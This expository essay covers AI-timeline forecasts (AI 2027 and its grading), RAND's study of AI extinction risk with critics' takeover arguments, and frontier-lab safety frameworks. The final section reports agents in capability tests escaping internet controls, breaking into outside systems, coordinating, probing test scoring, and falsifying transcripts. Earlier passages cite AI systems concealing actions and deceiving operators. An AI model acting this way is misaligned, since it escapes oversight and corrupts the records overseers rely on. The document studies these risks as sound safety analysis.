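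The title has misled some readers about the date. For the writers, 2027 was the mode, the most likely year for AI to overtake people. Their medians, the years by which they thought there was a 50% chance of this happening, were later because they also gave some probability to dates far in the future. Kokotajlo's median had moved from 2027 to 2028 before publication. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning there is about a one in five chance that things go at least this fast. The team kept 2027 because it was still Kokotajlo's most likely year and, Alexander admitted, because changing it would have been annoying.

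### Writing forwards

Kokotajlo had used the method before in *What 2026 looks like*, which he published in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT's release. He wrote a history of 2022, then wrote each year through 2026 on the assumption that the preceding years had gone as he described. He observed that most storytellers instead choose an ending and arrange events to reach it. He expected the real world to diverge quickly from his version.

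Kokotajlo's essay diverged from reality less than he expected. *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) grades 35 of its predictions for 2022 to 2024, of which 19 were correct, 9 ambiguous or partly correct, and 7 wrong. Accuracy fell from seven out of nine for 2022 to seven out of sixteen for 2024. Kokotajlo foresaw American controls on chip exports, training runs costing over $100 million, and models that write notes to themselves before answering. He also expected AI propaganda to help split the internet into separate political territories, which has not happened. He told Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, that getting the exact years right was partly luck. The essay is also a selected example, because few people revisit forecasts that turned out badly. Kokotajlo wrote it for a workshop, and a fairer test would grade everything the participants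 wrote.

For AI 2027, the team again worked one period at a time until they reached an ending, then scrapped the draft and started over. More than 100 people gave feedback. For the period up to the end of 2026, the team relied heavily on extending trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. After that, the story depends on how much AI speeds up AI research, and the team thought it plausible that the events of 2027 would happen up to five times faster or slower.

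A writer who works forwards cannot simply pick the likeliest event each month. Lifland gives the example of something very strange that has a 3% chance of happening in any month. The best guess for each month is that it won't happen, so a writer who always follows the best guess will produce two uneventful years. But the probability that it happens at least once in 24 months is

1 − 0.97²⁴ ≈ 0.52

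A realistic story therefore has to include some individually unlikely events. Lifland suspects the team included too few, although each one gives critics something to attack.

### War games

The team also tested its ideas in war games. The AI Futures Project's *About Us* page describes a four-hour exercise for 8 to 14 players, which the team has run more than 30 times with AI researchers, congressional staff, journalists and others. The game starts in the scenario's April 2027, when an American company has just built a superhuman coder and China has stolen it. The team regards this as the last point at which the story is close to a robust prediction. Most games end with somebody building superintelligence. All of them include cyberattacks, some include an invasion of Taiwan, and a few have escalated to a third world war.

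A lone writer can make every character do what the plot needs, and war games help correct for this. Someone playing China wants China to do well and will look for moves that the American players have overlooked. If players repeatedly fail to persuade the person playing the president to agree to a pause, a chapter in which the president does agree needs a better reason for that decision.

However, the results are not probabilities. If, hypothetically, 3 out of 30 games ended in world war, that would not mean the chance of such a war is 10%. All 30 games began with a stolen model and a close race, so at best the figure would apply only if those things happened. The organisers also chose the rules and the players, who had four hours for decisions that would take governments months, and nothing to lose if they started a war out of curiosity. Running 3,000 games would show more precisely how often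 such games end in war, but would not remove these differences between the game and the world.

### The model behind the date

The story came with a model of when a superhuman coder would arrive. The AI Futures Project's *Timelines Forecast* uses two methods. One extends METR's trend in time horizons until they reach the length a superhuman coder would need. The other estimates when AI will master RE-Bench, a benchmark of AI research tasks, and then adds time for each remaining gap between the benchmark and real work. *Comments on AI 2027*, a post on LessWrong, raises the objection that people tend to discover new gaps once AI has closed the old ones. The reply there was that earlier benchmarks were more obviously different from real work.

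Lifland's overall median was 2030, and his co-author Nikola Jurkovic's was 2028. *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027* also includes an independent estimate of 2033 from the forecasting company FutureSearch, six years later than in the story. FutureSearch's forecasters thought that governments might intervene, and that leading companies might have setbacks and would not put all their effort into superhuman coders.

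The blogger titotal went through the model's code and found more basic problems. Part of the forecast used a curve in which each doubling of the length of tasks AI can do takes 10% less time than the last. The OECD later adopted this curve for its accelerating scenario. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the curve becomes infinite after 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months, whatever the starting point. An AI that could do a billionth of a second of human work in 2025 would therefore become able to do tasks of any length on the same day as one that started at 15 minutes. The first version of the model also treated the 10% as certain, although no data supported that exact figure and the result depended heavily on it.

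Kokotajlo and Lifland paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes, dropped one of their arguments and agreed that the choice of curve was fairly arbitrary. They still thought progress might speed up in this way, arguing that going from 100-year to 1,000-year tasks probably takes less new skill than going from one-day to ten-day tasks. They also defended making estimates where there is no data, and challenged critics to produce a better model.

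They have a point, because leaving a factor out of a model is a guess that it has no effect. But when a model is this sensitive to numbers its makers chose by judgment, its output is little more than their judgment in another form. Lifland told Filan that the timelines model came late in the project and served mainly to explain the team's reasoning, since moving the story to 2028 or 2029 would have been a lot of work. The story's date therefore did not come from the simulation.

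In December 2025 the team replaced the model with the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which put full automation of coding three to five years later, largely because it assumed less help from AI before that point. FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) reports that by January 2026 Kokotajlo's median had moved to late 2029 and Lifland's to early 2032. In April both forecasters moved their medians about a year and a half earlier, after time horizons began to double every four months and new coding agents impressed them. FutureSearch moved its own forecast from 2032 to 2031.

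These revisions are small compared with the uncertainty in the forecasts. Early in 2026, Lifland gave about a 20% chance that AI would fully automate coding by the end of 2027, and about a 25% chance that it would take until the late 2030s or longer.

### Grading the first year

Most AI forecasters are graded on separate questions, but Kokotajlo's team grades its forecast as a whole. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) explains that the team writes down a detailed trajectory, waits, and then checks whether events are roughly following it. If they are, the team estimates how fast and adjusts the rest of the forecast to match. A pace of 1 means that events are keeping up with the scenario, and 0.5 means that they are taking twice as long.

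The February 2026 grades put the overall pace of the quantitative predictions at about 65%. Some of the results were:

| Prediction | In the scenario | In reality |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company reaches a valuation of $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
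| Leading American company's lead over its rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

AI 2027 predicted that a company would reach a $500 billion valuation two months after the scenario's publication. OpenAI took about six months, roughly a third of the predicted pace. The best score on SWE-bench Verified was 72% when the team wrote the scenario. The team expected it to rise by 13 points, but it rose by 2.5.

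The team then used the overall figure to move the later dates. In the scenario, AI goes from automating coding to superintelligence during 2027, which is to say between about 21 and 32 months after publication. At 65% of the speed, this becomes

21 / 0.65 ≈ 32 months, or December 2027
32 / 0.65 ≈ 49 months, or May 2029

The team expected growth in computing power and research staff to slow down, and with that adjustment got mid-2028 to mid-2030.

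In August 2026 the team revised its estimate of the pace to roughly 70 to 90%. It calculated that at 75%, AI would fully automate coding in mid-2027. Progress may well have sped up, but the new estimate is not comparable with the earlier one because the team had also dropped its older predictions from the calculation. These included predictions of benchmark scores for mid-2025, where progress had been surprisingly slow. Dropping old predictions is reasonable when measuring current speed, but it would have raised the estimate even if progress had not sped up.

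The August grades also included a clear miss. In the scenario, China's leader commits the country to AI in mid-2026 and begins to nationalise its research. By then, one collective uses nearly half of the country's AI computing power, with a vast new data centre at a nuclear power station. The team saw no sign of this and thought it would probably have heard if it were happening. The scenario was more accurate about the gap between Chinese and American AI. It put the best Chinese models about six months behind, and one analysis put the real gap at about four months.

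### What a pace figure assumes

The figure of 65% of the predicted pace cannot describe an event that never happens. If China never merges its AI companies, moving the scenario's dates back will not correct that part of the forecast. The merger also matters later in the story, where OpenBrain's executives hesitate to pause Agent-4 because a Chinese rival with a stolen model and state backing is two months behind. Without that rival, they might decide differently. But the real American companies are much closer together than those in the story, which could make it harder for any one of them to stop. Both differences could change which ending is more likely, and the pace figure does not measure either.

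The result also depends on the averaging method. The team grouped its predictions into categories and averaged the categories, which gave 58 to 66%. Treating the 15 predictions individually gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Superintelligence would arrive in late 2029 at 58% of the scenario's pace, and in mid-2028 at 84%.

The team preferred to average by category because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which it considers less informative than what AI can do. In the LessWrong discussion of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, a reader quoted a review of an older forecast by the researcher Ajeya Cotra. She had come close on spending and the price of computing but put algorithmic progress at 30% a year when it was 200%. This supports the team's view, since her accuracy about computing did not extend to other parts of AI progress. Still, fixing the averaging rule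 before seeing the results would leave less room for doubt.

Even what was predicted can be uncertain. The team compared METR's measurements of AI's time horizon for coding, at 80% reliability, with a typical path from its April 2025 model, and got a pace of 1.04. But the graph it originally published contained an error, and measured against that graph's curve, the pace was 0.66. The first comparison is the better test of the model, and the second of what readers were told to expect.

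A good early score on this measure may not last, because the predicted curve gets steeper. By the end of 2026, a typical path at the scenario's speed has AI succeeding 80% of the time on coding tasks that take a person about 120 hours, or three working weeks. METR's November estimates for the best public models reached up to 27 hours, but for a 50% success rate. GPT-5's 80% figure was about a fifth of its 50% figure, and the same ratio today would give roughly five hours. METR has changed its tasks since it measured GPT-5, so the comparison is rough, but the gap between five hours and 120 is too large for that to matter much.

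All these grades come from people whose reputations are at stake. They have published a spreadsheet of every quantitative prediction and its result so that others can redo the calculations. They acknowledged the graph error only after titotal pointed it out. Some grades remain debatable. For example, one reader asked how the team could grade the size of the leading company's lead without saying which company was leading.

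There is less outside grading. The nearest thing is a retrospective by FutureSearch, which had contributed to the original forecasts. Its writer found the story hard to score, since nobody can count how many details were right, and listed parallels instead. In the scenario, training an AI to write code also makes it a good hacker. This closely matches what Anthropic reported in April 2026 about Claude Mythos Preview, which it released to only about 40 organisations. A much looser parallel pairs the American government's decision to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk with a line in which officials sideline individual "AI safety sympathizers" in 2027. Anybody who searches a story this long for resemblances will find some, so parallels chosen afterwards are weaker evidence than predictions listed in advance.

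### Detail and its uses

Another complaint is about the scenario's narrative form. *SE Gyges' response to AI 2027* argues that the thriller about an arms race with China overwhelms the case for AI safety. Lifland values the story because it feels "more pressing or real" to readers than an abstract argument. The same effect makes it risky, because a motive or a named character can make an event seem more likely without being evidence for it.

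Kokotajlo agrees that a complete story is far less likely to be true than a few specific claims. He told Collier that he sees such stories as a complement to ordinary forecasting. Writing one can show that an idea is more coherent than the writer thought, or that it has plot holes that nobody can fix. It also helps people arguing about abstractions such as "fast takeoff" see where they disagree.

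A scenario as detailed as AI 2027 is almost certain to be wrong somewhere, but most of its details can still be right. If a scenario contains 20 independent details, each with an 80% chance of being correct, the probability that all of them are correct is 0.8²⁰, or about 1%, but on average 16 will be. It is more useful to watch the events that the rest of the scenario depends on than to ask whether the whole scenario will come true. Much of AI 2027's plot depends on the theft of the model and the speed-up of AI research, while very little depends on the protest of 10,000 people in Washington in late 2026.

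Several scenarios would be more useful than one, because readers who know only one detailed future are likely to anchor on it. The AI 2027 team offered $2,500 for each good alternative scenario, but Lifland was disappointed by how few interesting ones appeared.

### A plan instead of a prediction

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published a second long scenario, *AI 2040*, which it introduces as "a recommendation, not a prediction". In it, the United States and China agree on a verified deal to prevent runaway improvement in AI, which delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Researchers use the extra decade to make AI safe, and according to Rodriguez and Cox the economy still roughly doubles every year.

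The team's grading method cannot be applied to the plan, because nobody forecast that the two governments would sign an agreement. The plan would fail if they carried it out and it didn't work, for example because inspectors could not find hidden data centres, or if no real government could adopt it. A reader of the announcement questioned whether governments could adopt it, objecting that it seems to assume that by 2028 political leaders will think about AI as safety researchers do, and will connect it with China. The reader also asked why an American government that was frightened of AI companies, and under pressure from voters who disliked them, would not take them over.

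The plan still contains predictions. Filan suggested that in the slowdown ending the team had forecast what governments would do and been hopeful about the technical work, while in the new scenario they were hopeful about governments and forecast the technical work. Lifland thought this was a good way to put it. The technical claims can therefore turn out wrong even if no treaty is signed, and engineers can start testing the proposed verification methods now.

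## RAND's attempt to describe how AI could cause extinction

In May 2025, a month after the AI 2027 team published the scenario it found most plausible, Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon of RAND published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. They tried to describe a way for AI to kill everyone, although they thought nobody could. Sixteen months later, Axios took up the public's question of how exactly that would happen.

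The RAND researchers hypothesised that no one can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat to humanity. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Vermeer argued that people are too adaptable, numerous and widely scattered for any tool an AI might get hold of to reach them all. The researchers started out as sceptics, but a single convincing scenario would have proved them wrong, so they set out to write one.

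They asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, and left aside whether it would try. Vermeer doubted that probability forecasts, which often put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 0 to 10%, were much use to policymakers. Leaving out motives also suits the hypothesis, because an AI's goals make no difference to the risk of extinction if killing everyone is impossible. This avoids having to guess what a hypothetical AI would want.

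The team also took "extinction" literally, to mean the death of every human being. A disaster that killed 99% of people would leave about 80 million alive and so count in favour of the hypothesis. This definition keeps the question clear, but it means the study has no bearing on the many p(doom) estimates that include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control.

### Nuclear weapons, pathogens and geoengineering

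The researchers examined three dangers commonly regarded as threats to human existence. For nuclear war, they considered an AI that could launch all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads. They concluded that the explosions, fallout and nuclear winter would be cataclysmic but would probably leave survivors who could rebuild the species.

The RAND team was less sure about pathogens. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would still leave about 800,000, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. To leave fewer than 4,000 people out of 8 billion, a disease would have to kill more than 99.99995% of them. Some communities would also isolate themselves as soon as they understood the threat. The AI would have to find and kill them after losing the people who kept its power stations and data centres running. The team could not determine whether pathogens were a likely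 extinction risk, and could not rule it out, according to *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), a news article in The Sociable that reproduces long passages of the report.

The third case was malicious geoengineering, meaning a deliberate attempt to make the climate unliveable. The team concluded that releasing enough of certain gases that trap far more heat than carbon dioxide could leave people nowhere to live. Faster warming of the ordinary kind would not be enough, because people would move, to the poles if necessary. The team called the release of these gases "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis", but could not work out how AI would be instrumental in bringing it about.

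The hypothesis therefore survived mainly because of the words "AI" and "conclusively". The team had found one real threat in which AI had no clear role, and another that it could neither confirm nor rule out. It examined the dangers mostly one at a time, but acknowledged that a capable adversary might combine them. A second attack could kill the survivors of the first, and a few scattered survivors would be more vulnerable to the next natural disaster.

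### Four capabilities to watch for

In all three cases, the team found that an AI would need the same four capabilities:

- the objective of causing extinction
- control over the physical systems that create the threat, such as chemical plants
- the ability to keep operating without human maintainers
- the ability to persuade or deceive people, and to avoid detection for long enough

According to Vermeer, an AI that lacked any one of the four would fail. But Vermeer also thought it plausible that someone could create an AI with all of them, perhaps unintentionally.

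A requirement for four capabilities is less reassuring if they share a cause, as the failures of the warehouse's stop order and backup switch did. If each capability independently had a 10% chance of appearing in some future system, the chance of all four would be 0.1⁴, or 0.01%. But an advance in general intelligence could improve an AI's planning, persuasion and control of robots together. If one advance brought all four capabilities, the chance would be 10%, a thousand times higher.

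The team recommends watching for signs of these capabilities, and some signs of the fourth have already appeared. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* lists seven warning indicators and finds evidence of every one in experiments, academic research or systems in use. AI systems have concealed their actions, fabricated data to deceive their operators, and picked out vulnerable users to manipulate. Deceiving one operator is still much easier than hiding a worldwide industrial project from every government for years. RAND researchers warn in a separate paper that millions of robots may be only "a software update away" from serving a hostile AI. To survive without people, an AI would need much more than robots that can move and carry things, because chips and power lines wear out and replacing them takes whole industries.

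Some of the four signs are easier to see than others. An AI that is good at deception would hide an objective of causing extinction, so as AI systems get better at deceiving people, it becomes less reassuring that none has revealed such an objective. Factories that can run and repair themselves are much harder to hide, so the second and third signs give better warning than the first.

### Taking control first

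The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch nonprofit, replied in June 2025 that the team had overlooked the most important route to extinction, in which an AI first seizes power. It argued that people who seize power seldom do so by killing everyone in the territory they want. Its example was the German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940, which killed 1,150 people, about 0.01% of the Netherlands' 9 million inhabitants, before the country surrendered. An AI might likewise need to kill only enough people to make the rest give up. Once in control, it could cause extinction by any method and over any length of time.

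This would remove the main obstacle in RAND's pathogen case, which is that isolated communities are safe from an attack that has to succeed within months. An AI in power could search for them for centuries. It also would not need robots at first, because it could force or pay people to do its work. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, a later post by the same critics, describes an AI that kills 1% of the world's population and frightens the rest into submission.

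This would be harder than the example of Rotterdam suggests. The German army had already invaded when the bombs fell, and it was there to enforce the surrender. An AI would need some equivalent, and killing 1% of the world's population means killing 80 million people. But the end of the occupation supports the critics' argument. Other countries' armies drove the Germans out of the Netherlands after five years, and an AI that ruled the whole world would face no outside armies.

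The reply also depends on a strong meaning of "control". Another RAND report, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), defines loss of control as the failure of human oversight to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. An AI agent that escapes from a test and breaks into another company's computers could meet that definition if the damage were serious enough, even though it would not govern anyone. The Observatory means something closer to sovereignty, so evidence that AI systems sometimes escape oversight supports only the first step of its argument.

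The two sides mainly disagree about whether people would still be in charge when the killing began, which also affects whether an AI would need to intend extinction. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) argues that the chief worry is an AI that harms people only as a by-product of its goals, as Bostrom's paperclip maker does. Vermeer's team held that extinction was implausible unless someone intended it. For geoengineering, the team reasoned that releasing so much gas would require hiding the work from human observers, which nobody would do by accident. That reasoning is good as long as observers can stop the work, but an AI that already ruled the world would have nothing to hide and could make the planet uninhabitable for some purpose of its own.

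RAND's three cases cannot test whether an AI could cause extinction as a by-product of pursuing some other goal, because each case requires an AI that intends to kill people. *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024) addresses this kind of problem by asking which properties a model needs to be informative about the argument that pursuing almost any goal to the extreme would cause extinction. A model that leaves out by-products cannot provide evidence against an argument about them.

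The critics have not explained how the AI would gain control. It would still have to get hold of physical systems and deceive or intimidate a great many people, which are two of RAND's four requirements. Their argument shows that extinction would be much easier after a takeover, but not that a takeover is likely or that an AI in control would kill everyone.

One of RAND's exercises gives some idea of how governments might respond to an attempt to cause extinction. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of a scenario in which participants play the American president's senior security advisers during a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Vermeer was one of the organisers. Many participants said that the country's present capabilities would be insufficient, and that an effective response might be nearly impossible if an AI was responsible. They also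 favoured incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or an AI, so confusion about the culprit could use up the time available to respond. The exercise is not evidence that an AI could spread through as many computers as it did in the scenario, because the organisers wrote that spread into the scenario.

### What a failed search proves

Vermeer's hypothesis is a claim about every possible scenario. One coherent scenario in which AI causes extinction would refute it, even if that scenario were extremely unlikely. Finding fault with three scenarios does not prove it, because another might be coherent.

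An unsuccessful search is still some evidence, and how much depends on how good the search was. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that a workable path to extinction exists, and that the team would find such a path with probability q. If the team finds nothing, the chance that a path exists falls to

(1 − q) / (2 − q)

The result is 9% if q = 0.9, which makes the search very informative, but 47% if q = 0.1, which means the search changed almost nothing. Three researchers studying three familiar dangers might have a high q for paths that rely on present-day science, but their q must be close to zero for methods that only a superintelligence would think of.

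The political scientist James Fearon has asked how anyone can usefully define a superintelligence that, by hypothesis, people cannot currently conceive of. Rendall and colleagues read this as an argument for discounting the threat, and reply that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable. Viruses were hard to conceive of before modern medicine, yet biological warfare turned out to be a real danger. They are right, but a threat that nobody can conceive of may also be very improbable, and the history of viruses gives no way to tell whether it is.

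Showing that something is impossible requires an argument that covers every path to it. RAND's nuclear case comes close. The team assumed that its hypothetical AI had every warhead in the world and still expected survivors, so the conclusion does not depend on how the AI obtained them. The argument would fail only if the team had underestimated the damage, if someone built many more weapons, or if the AI killed the survivors by other means. The pathogen case has no such upper limit, which is partly why the team could not settle it.

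Vermeer has since looked for more limits of this kind. Vermeer and Heitzenrater's *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable* argues that computation, information theory and physics would constrain even a superintelligence, and that defenders can build on those constraints. It also argues that an AI could not count on persuading people, especially if several have to approve an action together. But limits on what people will believe are much less certain than limits set by physics, and a forged order that fooled one approver might fool them all. The critics said they would be excited if such a system worked, but pointed out that human attackers have already defeated many of the safeguards RAND proposes.

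If the team had worked out exactly how an AI could cause extinction through the geoengineering scenario, it would have refuted the hypothesis, but it would not have shown whether the chance of this happening was one in ten or one in a billion. That chance also depends on whether anyone builds such an AI, what the AI wants and whether people stop it, which the study did not set out to examine.

Vermeer nevertheless draws a policy conclusion that needs at least a rough probability of extinction. He argues against shutting down AI development, on the grounds that people should not give up its benefits to avoid "a potential but highly uncertain catastrophe". That may be the right decision if the chance of extinction is one in a billion, but it is much harder to defend at the 10% that some forecasters give, and the study offers no reason to prefer either figure. His other recommendations depend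 less on the probability, because having fewer nuclear weapons, restricting the most powerful greenhouse gases, watching for new pandemics and investing in AI safety research would all reduce other dangers even if AI could never kill everyone.

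## Threat models in AI companies' safety frameworks

AI companies mostly plan for smaller disasters than the extinction scenarios RAND's researchers looked for, because they have to decide whether their next model needs stronger safeguards. One example is an attack that shuts down a large firm's computers. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, a group of companies promised to publish safety frameworks, which are policies on how they identify, test for and limit catastrophic risks. Twelve had done so by December 2025. Threat models are supposed to connect the disasters these companies fear with the tests they run.

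### When the AI is a possible adversary

In computer security, a threat model begins with an asset, something worth protecting. In the warehouse, the asset was the packers' safety, and the engineer added a safeguard to block each step a dismissed technician might take to endanger it.

A threat model should also record which attackers the safeguards are not meant to stop. In May 2025, Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers that one of its security standards had to withstand, according to its policy history (Anthropic, 2026). Few companies could stop such people, so the exclusion may be realistic, but anyone who relies on the standard needs to know about it.

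Suppose the warehouse lets an AI system control the robots, and the engineer adds this system to the list of possible adversaries. The engineer can't simply cancel its password, because the system needs it to do its work. The system may ignore a stop order because its training rewarded it for moving parcels, so it can cause harm without intending any. It may behave well in a test because it recognises the test. If the company runs a hundred copies, they all have the same flaws and may fail together.

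In one respect, the system is easier to study than a technician, because the engineer can copy it, run the copy through the same afternoon a thousand times with one detail changed, and read much of its reasoning.

Companies now plan for both human and AI adversaries. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes two ways its model Astra could cause severe harm through cyberattacks. Malicious people could use it, or it could take unauthorised actions even if no user meant harm.

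### One scenario from Meta's framework

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) reproduces a scenario Meta calls "Cyber 1". It starts with an outcome Meta wants to prevent, which is AI breaking into a company's well-protected network from start to finish without human help. By "well protected", Meta means, for example, that the company has installed every security update and asks staff for a second proof of identity when they log in.

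Meta then describes the attack, in which the AI gets into the network, finds sensitive data, gains wider permissions, moves from machine to machine and copies the data out. The attacker can then demand a ransom or keep the company's most valuable secrets. The attack also has to be very quick or much cheaper than hiring criminals, because an AI that costs as much as criminals already charge would change little.

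Next, Meta names a capability that would make the attack possible. Its example is the ability to complete complex capture-the-flag challenges reliably and at a professional level. In these exercises, the attacker must retrieve a hidden piece of data, the flag, from a practice computer. Testers can measure this capability in a new model by giving it the exercises and counting its successes.

Meta sorts models into risk levels and asks whether a model would "uniquely enable" the scenario. Stelling and colleagues point out that this defines risk relative to what is already available. A model that could carry out Cyber 1 might therefore stay below the threshold if criminals could get the same help from a rival's model. At the critical level, Meta limits access to a small number of experts and commits to stopping development if its safeguards prove inadequate. For released models, it aims to reduce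 the risk to "moderate levels", which it does not define.

The weakest link in this reasoning is between the exercise and a real attack. A practice computer usually has no security staff who might notice an intruder, and the number of flags captured does not measure what a real attack would cost. A model could pass the exercises and still fail against a real company. It could also help a skilled criminal with the one step that had been too hard, even if it failed the exercises. Touzet and colleagues make the general point that capability scores are only inputs to a risk model. Somebody still has to estimate how likely the attack is and how much damage it would do.

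### OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) follows similar steps, with thresholds called High and Critical. OpenAI prioritizes a danger if it is plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and either instantaneous or irremediable. Requiring that a danger be measurable is practical, since a company cannot set a useful threshold for something it cannot test, but dangers that nobody can test for can be just as severe.

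In September 2026, Astra became the first model that OpenAI placed at the Critical level for cybersecurity. A model reaches this level if it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems, and build working attacks on them, without human help. It also reaches this level if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal. OpenAI tested Astra on automated benchmarks, and experts assessed it against a hardened browser and operating system. The company delayed parts of Astra's development, restricted access to its most advanced abilities and trained it to refuse more requests.

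In tests designed to get around its restrictions, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Suppose that an attacker made ten attempts, each with an independent 8.5% chance of success. The probability that at least one succeeded would be

1 − 0.915¹⁰ ≈ 0.59

Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI also monitors high-risk users more closely, partly to catch abuse spread over several conversations. The calculation shows only why a company cannot rely on refusals alone.

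Anthropic rewrote its framework in February 2026, and version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in July. The company still sets capability thresholds but now publishes Risk Reports too. In the first report, Anthropic weighed its models' capabilities against its safeguards for "a small number of particularly salient catastrophic risks". This comparison is closer to a risk model than a capability threshold is, because a capable model with strong safeguards may pose less risk than a weaker one with none. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* welcomes the extra transparency but notes that the reports still rely largely on what the company says about itself.

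Anthropic has also found it hard to apply one of its thresholds, which concerned AI that speeds up AI research. In February 2026, it judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but said that ruling this out was becoming increasingly difficult and more subjective than it would like. It therefore published a separate report on the risk that the model itself would commit sabotage. In April it had to clarify the threshold's wording, because readers could take a doubling of progress to mean either that AI capabilities improve twice as fast or that researchers are twice as productive.

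In the version of its framework that Stelling and colleagues reviewed, Google DeepMind generally set one threshold, called a Critical Capability Level, for each danger. It was the only company to cover all four areas the reviewers looked for, which were cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and AI research by AI. It also gave reasons for the security it recommended at each level, such as the possibility that attackers who stole a highly capable model might use it to build more powerful ones. However, it called its thresholds for misaligned AI exploratory and did not say how much risk from such AI it would accept.

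### How the frameworks scored

At the research organisation SaferAI, Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. For risk modelling, they checked whether companies mapped causal paths from an AI model to a harm, prioritised the most severe and probable risks, had outsiders validate the risk models, and updated them with the results of red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses.

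Meta scored highest for risk modelling (41%), followed by xAI (31%), and the others scored between 4% and 29%. xAI set out five steps by which AI could help somebody design a biological or chemical weapon, which the reviewers considered the best example in any framework. No company published probabilities or severities for its scenarios, so by Kaplan and Garrick's definition the companies had described hazards but not yet risks.

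The broader scores show that describing a threat well does not guarantee strong safeguards. Risk identification includes risk modelling, while risk treatment covers safeguards and monitoring.

| Company | Overall | Risk identification | Risk treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 26% | 41% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 32% | 38% |
| Meta | 21% | 23% | 20% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 22% | 27% |
| xAI | 16% | 22% | 5% |
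| Median of all twelve | 18% | 16% | 21% |

xAI had included specific capability thresholds in a draft of its framework but removed them from the final version of August 2025. Its model Grok 4, released the month before, had already exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyberattacks.

The scores measure what companies wrote down, so a company can score well while breaking its written promises, and good unwritten practices don't count. They also don't show whether a threshold is set at a sensible level. Another group, AI Lab Watch, rated Google DeepMind at 20% and Meta at 5%, because it looked at more than the frameworks. The reviewers assessed an older version of Anthropic's policy, and SaferAI had helped to write the framework of the company in third place, G42. The review is therefore more useful as a list of what the frameworks lack than as a ranking.

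### What the European code requires

The European Union's code of practice requires more than most of these frameworks contained. Besides the estimates of probability and severity mentioned earlier, signatories must write scenarios in appropriate number and detail and model them with methods that are at least state of the art. Every signatory must address four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to explain how the company meets its legal obligations, covers all four.

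Signatories also have to look for other risks that their models might create, including through open-ended testing that could reveal unexpected behaviour. Stelling and colleagues scored all twelve companies between 0 and 10% on this kind of search, so this requirement would probably change their practice more than any other part of the code. METR (2025) has written an example framework, based mainly on the code, for companies to adapt.

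Signing the code is voluntary, but the EU's AI Act binds providers of the most advanced general-purpose models whether they sign or not. Following the code is one way to show that they comply with the Act. Since 2 August 2026, the Act has let the European Commission evaluate these models, restrict their sale in the EU and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can therefore check for itself whether a company's scenarios match what its model can do.

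A California law instead allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework. This gives companies a reason to keep their promises but also to make vague ones, and Stelling and colleagues found many phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate". Requiring companies to model risks to an outside standard partly avoids this problem, although regulators still have to decide how much detail is enough.

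### The break-ins of 2026 as a test

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software, some of the agents broke into Hugging Face. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research then spent six days at OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers roughly 1,200 agents, which exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents joined the attack. In September, Anthropic assessed four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outsiders' systems during capture-the-flag exercises. Meta gives capture-the-flag exercises as an example of how to measure the capability behind Cyber 1.

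Several assumptions had failed.

| Assumption | What happened |
|---|---|
| Models under test cannot reach the internet | OpenAI's models got around the controls, and a configuration error left Anthropic's models connected |
| Agents work separately | OpenAI's agents communicated and divided up tasks |
| An attack serves someone who wants to do harm | OpenAI's agents mainly sought to learn how the test's scoring worked, and Claude models were trying to complete their exercises |
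| Records show what a model did | OpenAI's agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated |
| Tests before release reveal dangerous behaviour | Anthropic's tests did not warn it of misalignment this severe |

METR's investigation was itself limited, because the records were so long that the researchers had to leave much of the analysis to often unreliable AI agents, and because OpenAI could redact non-public information.

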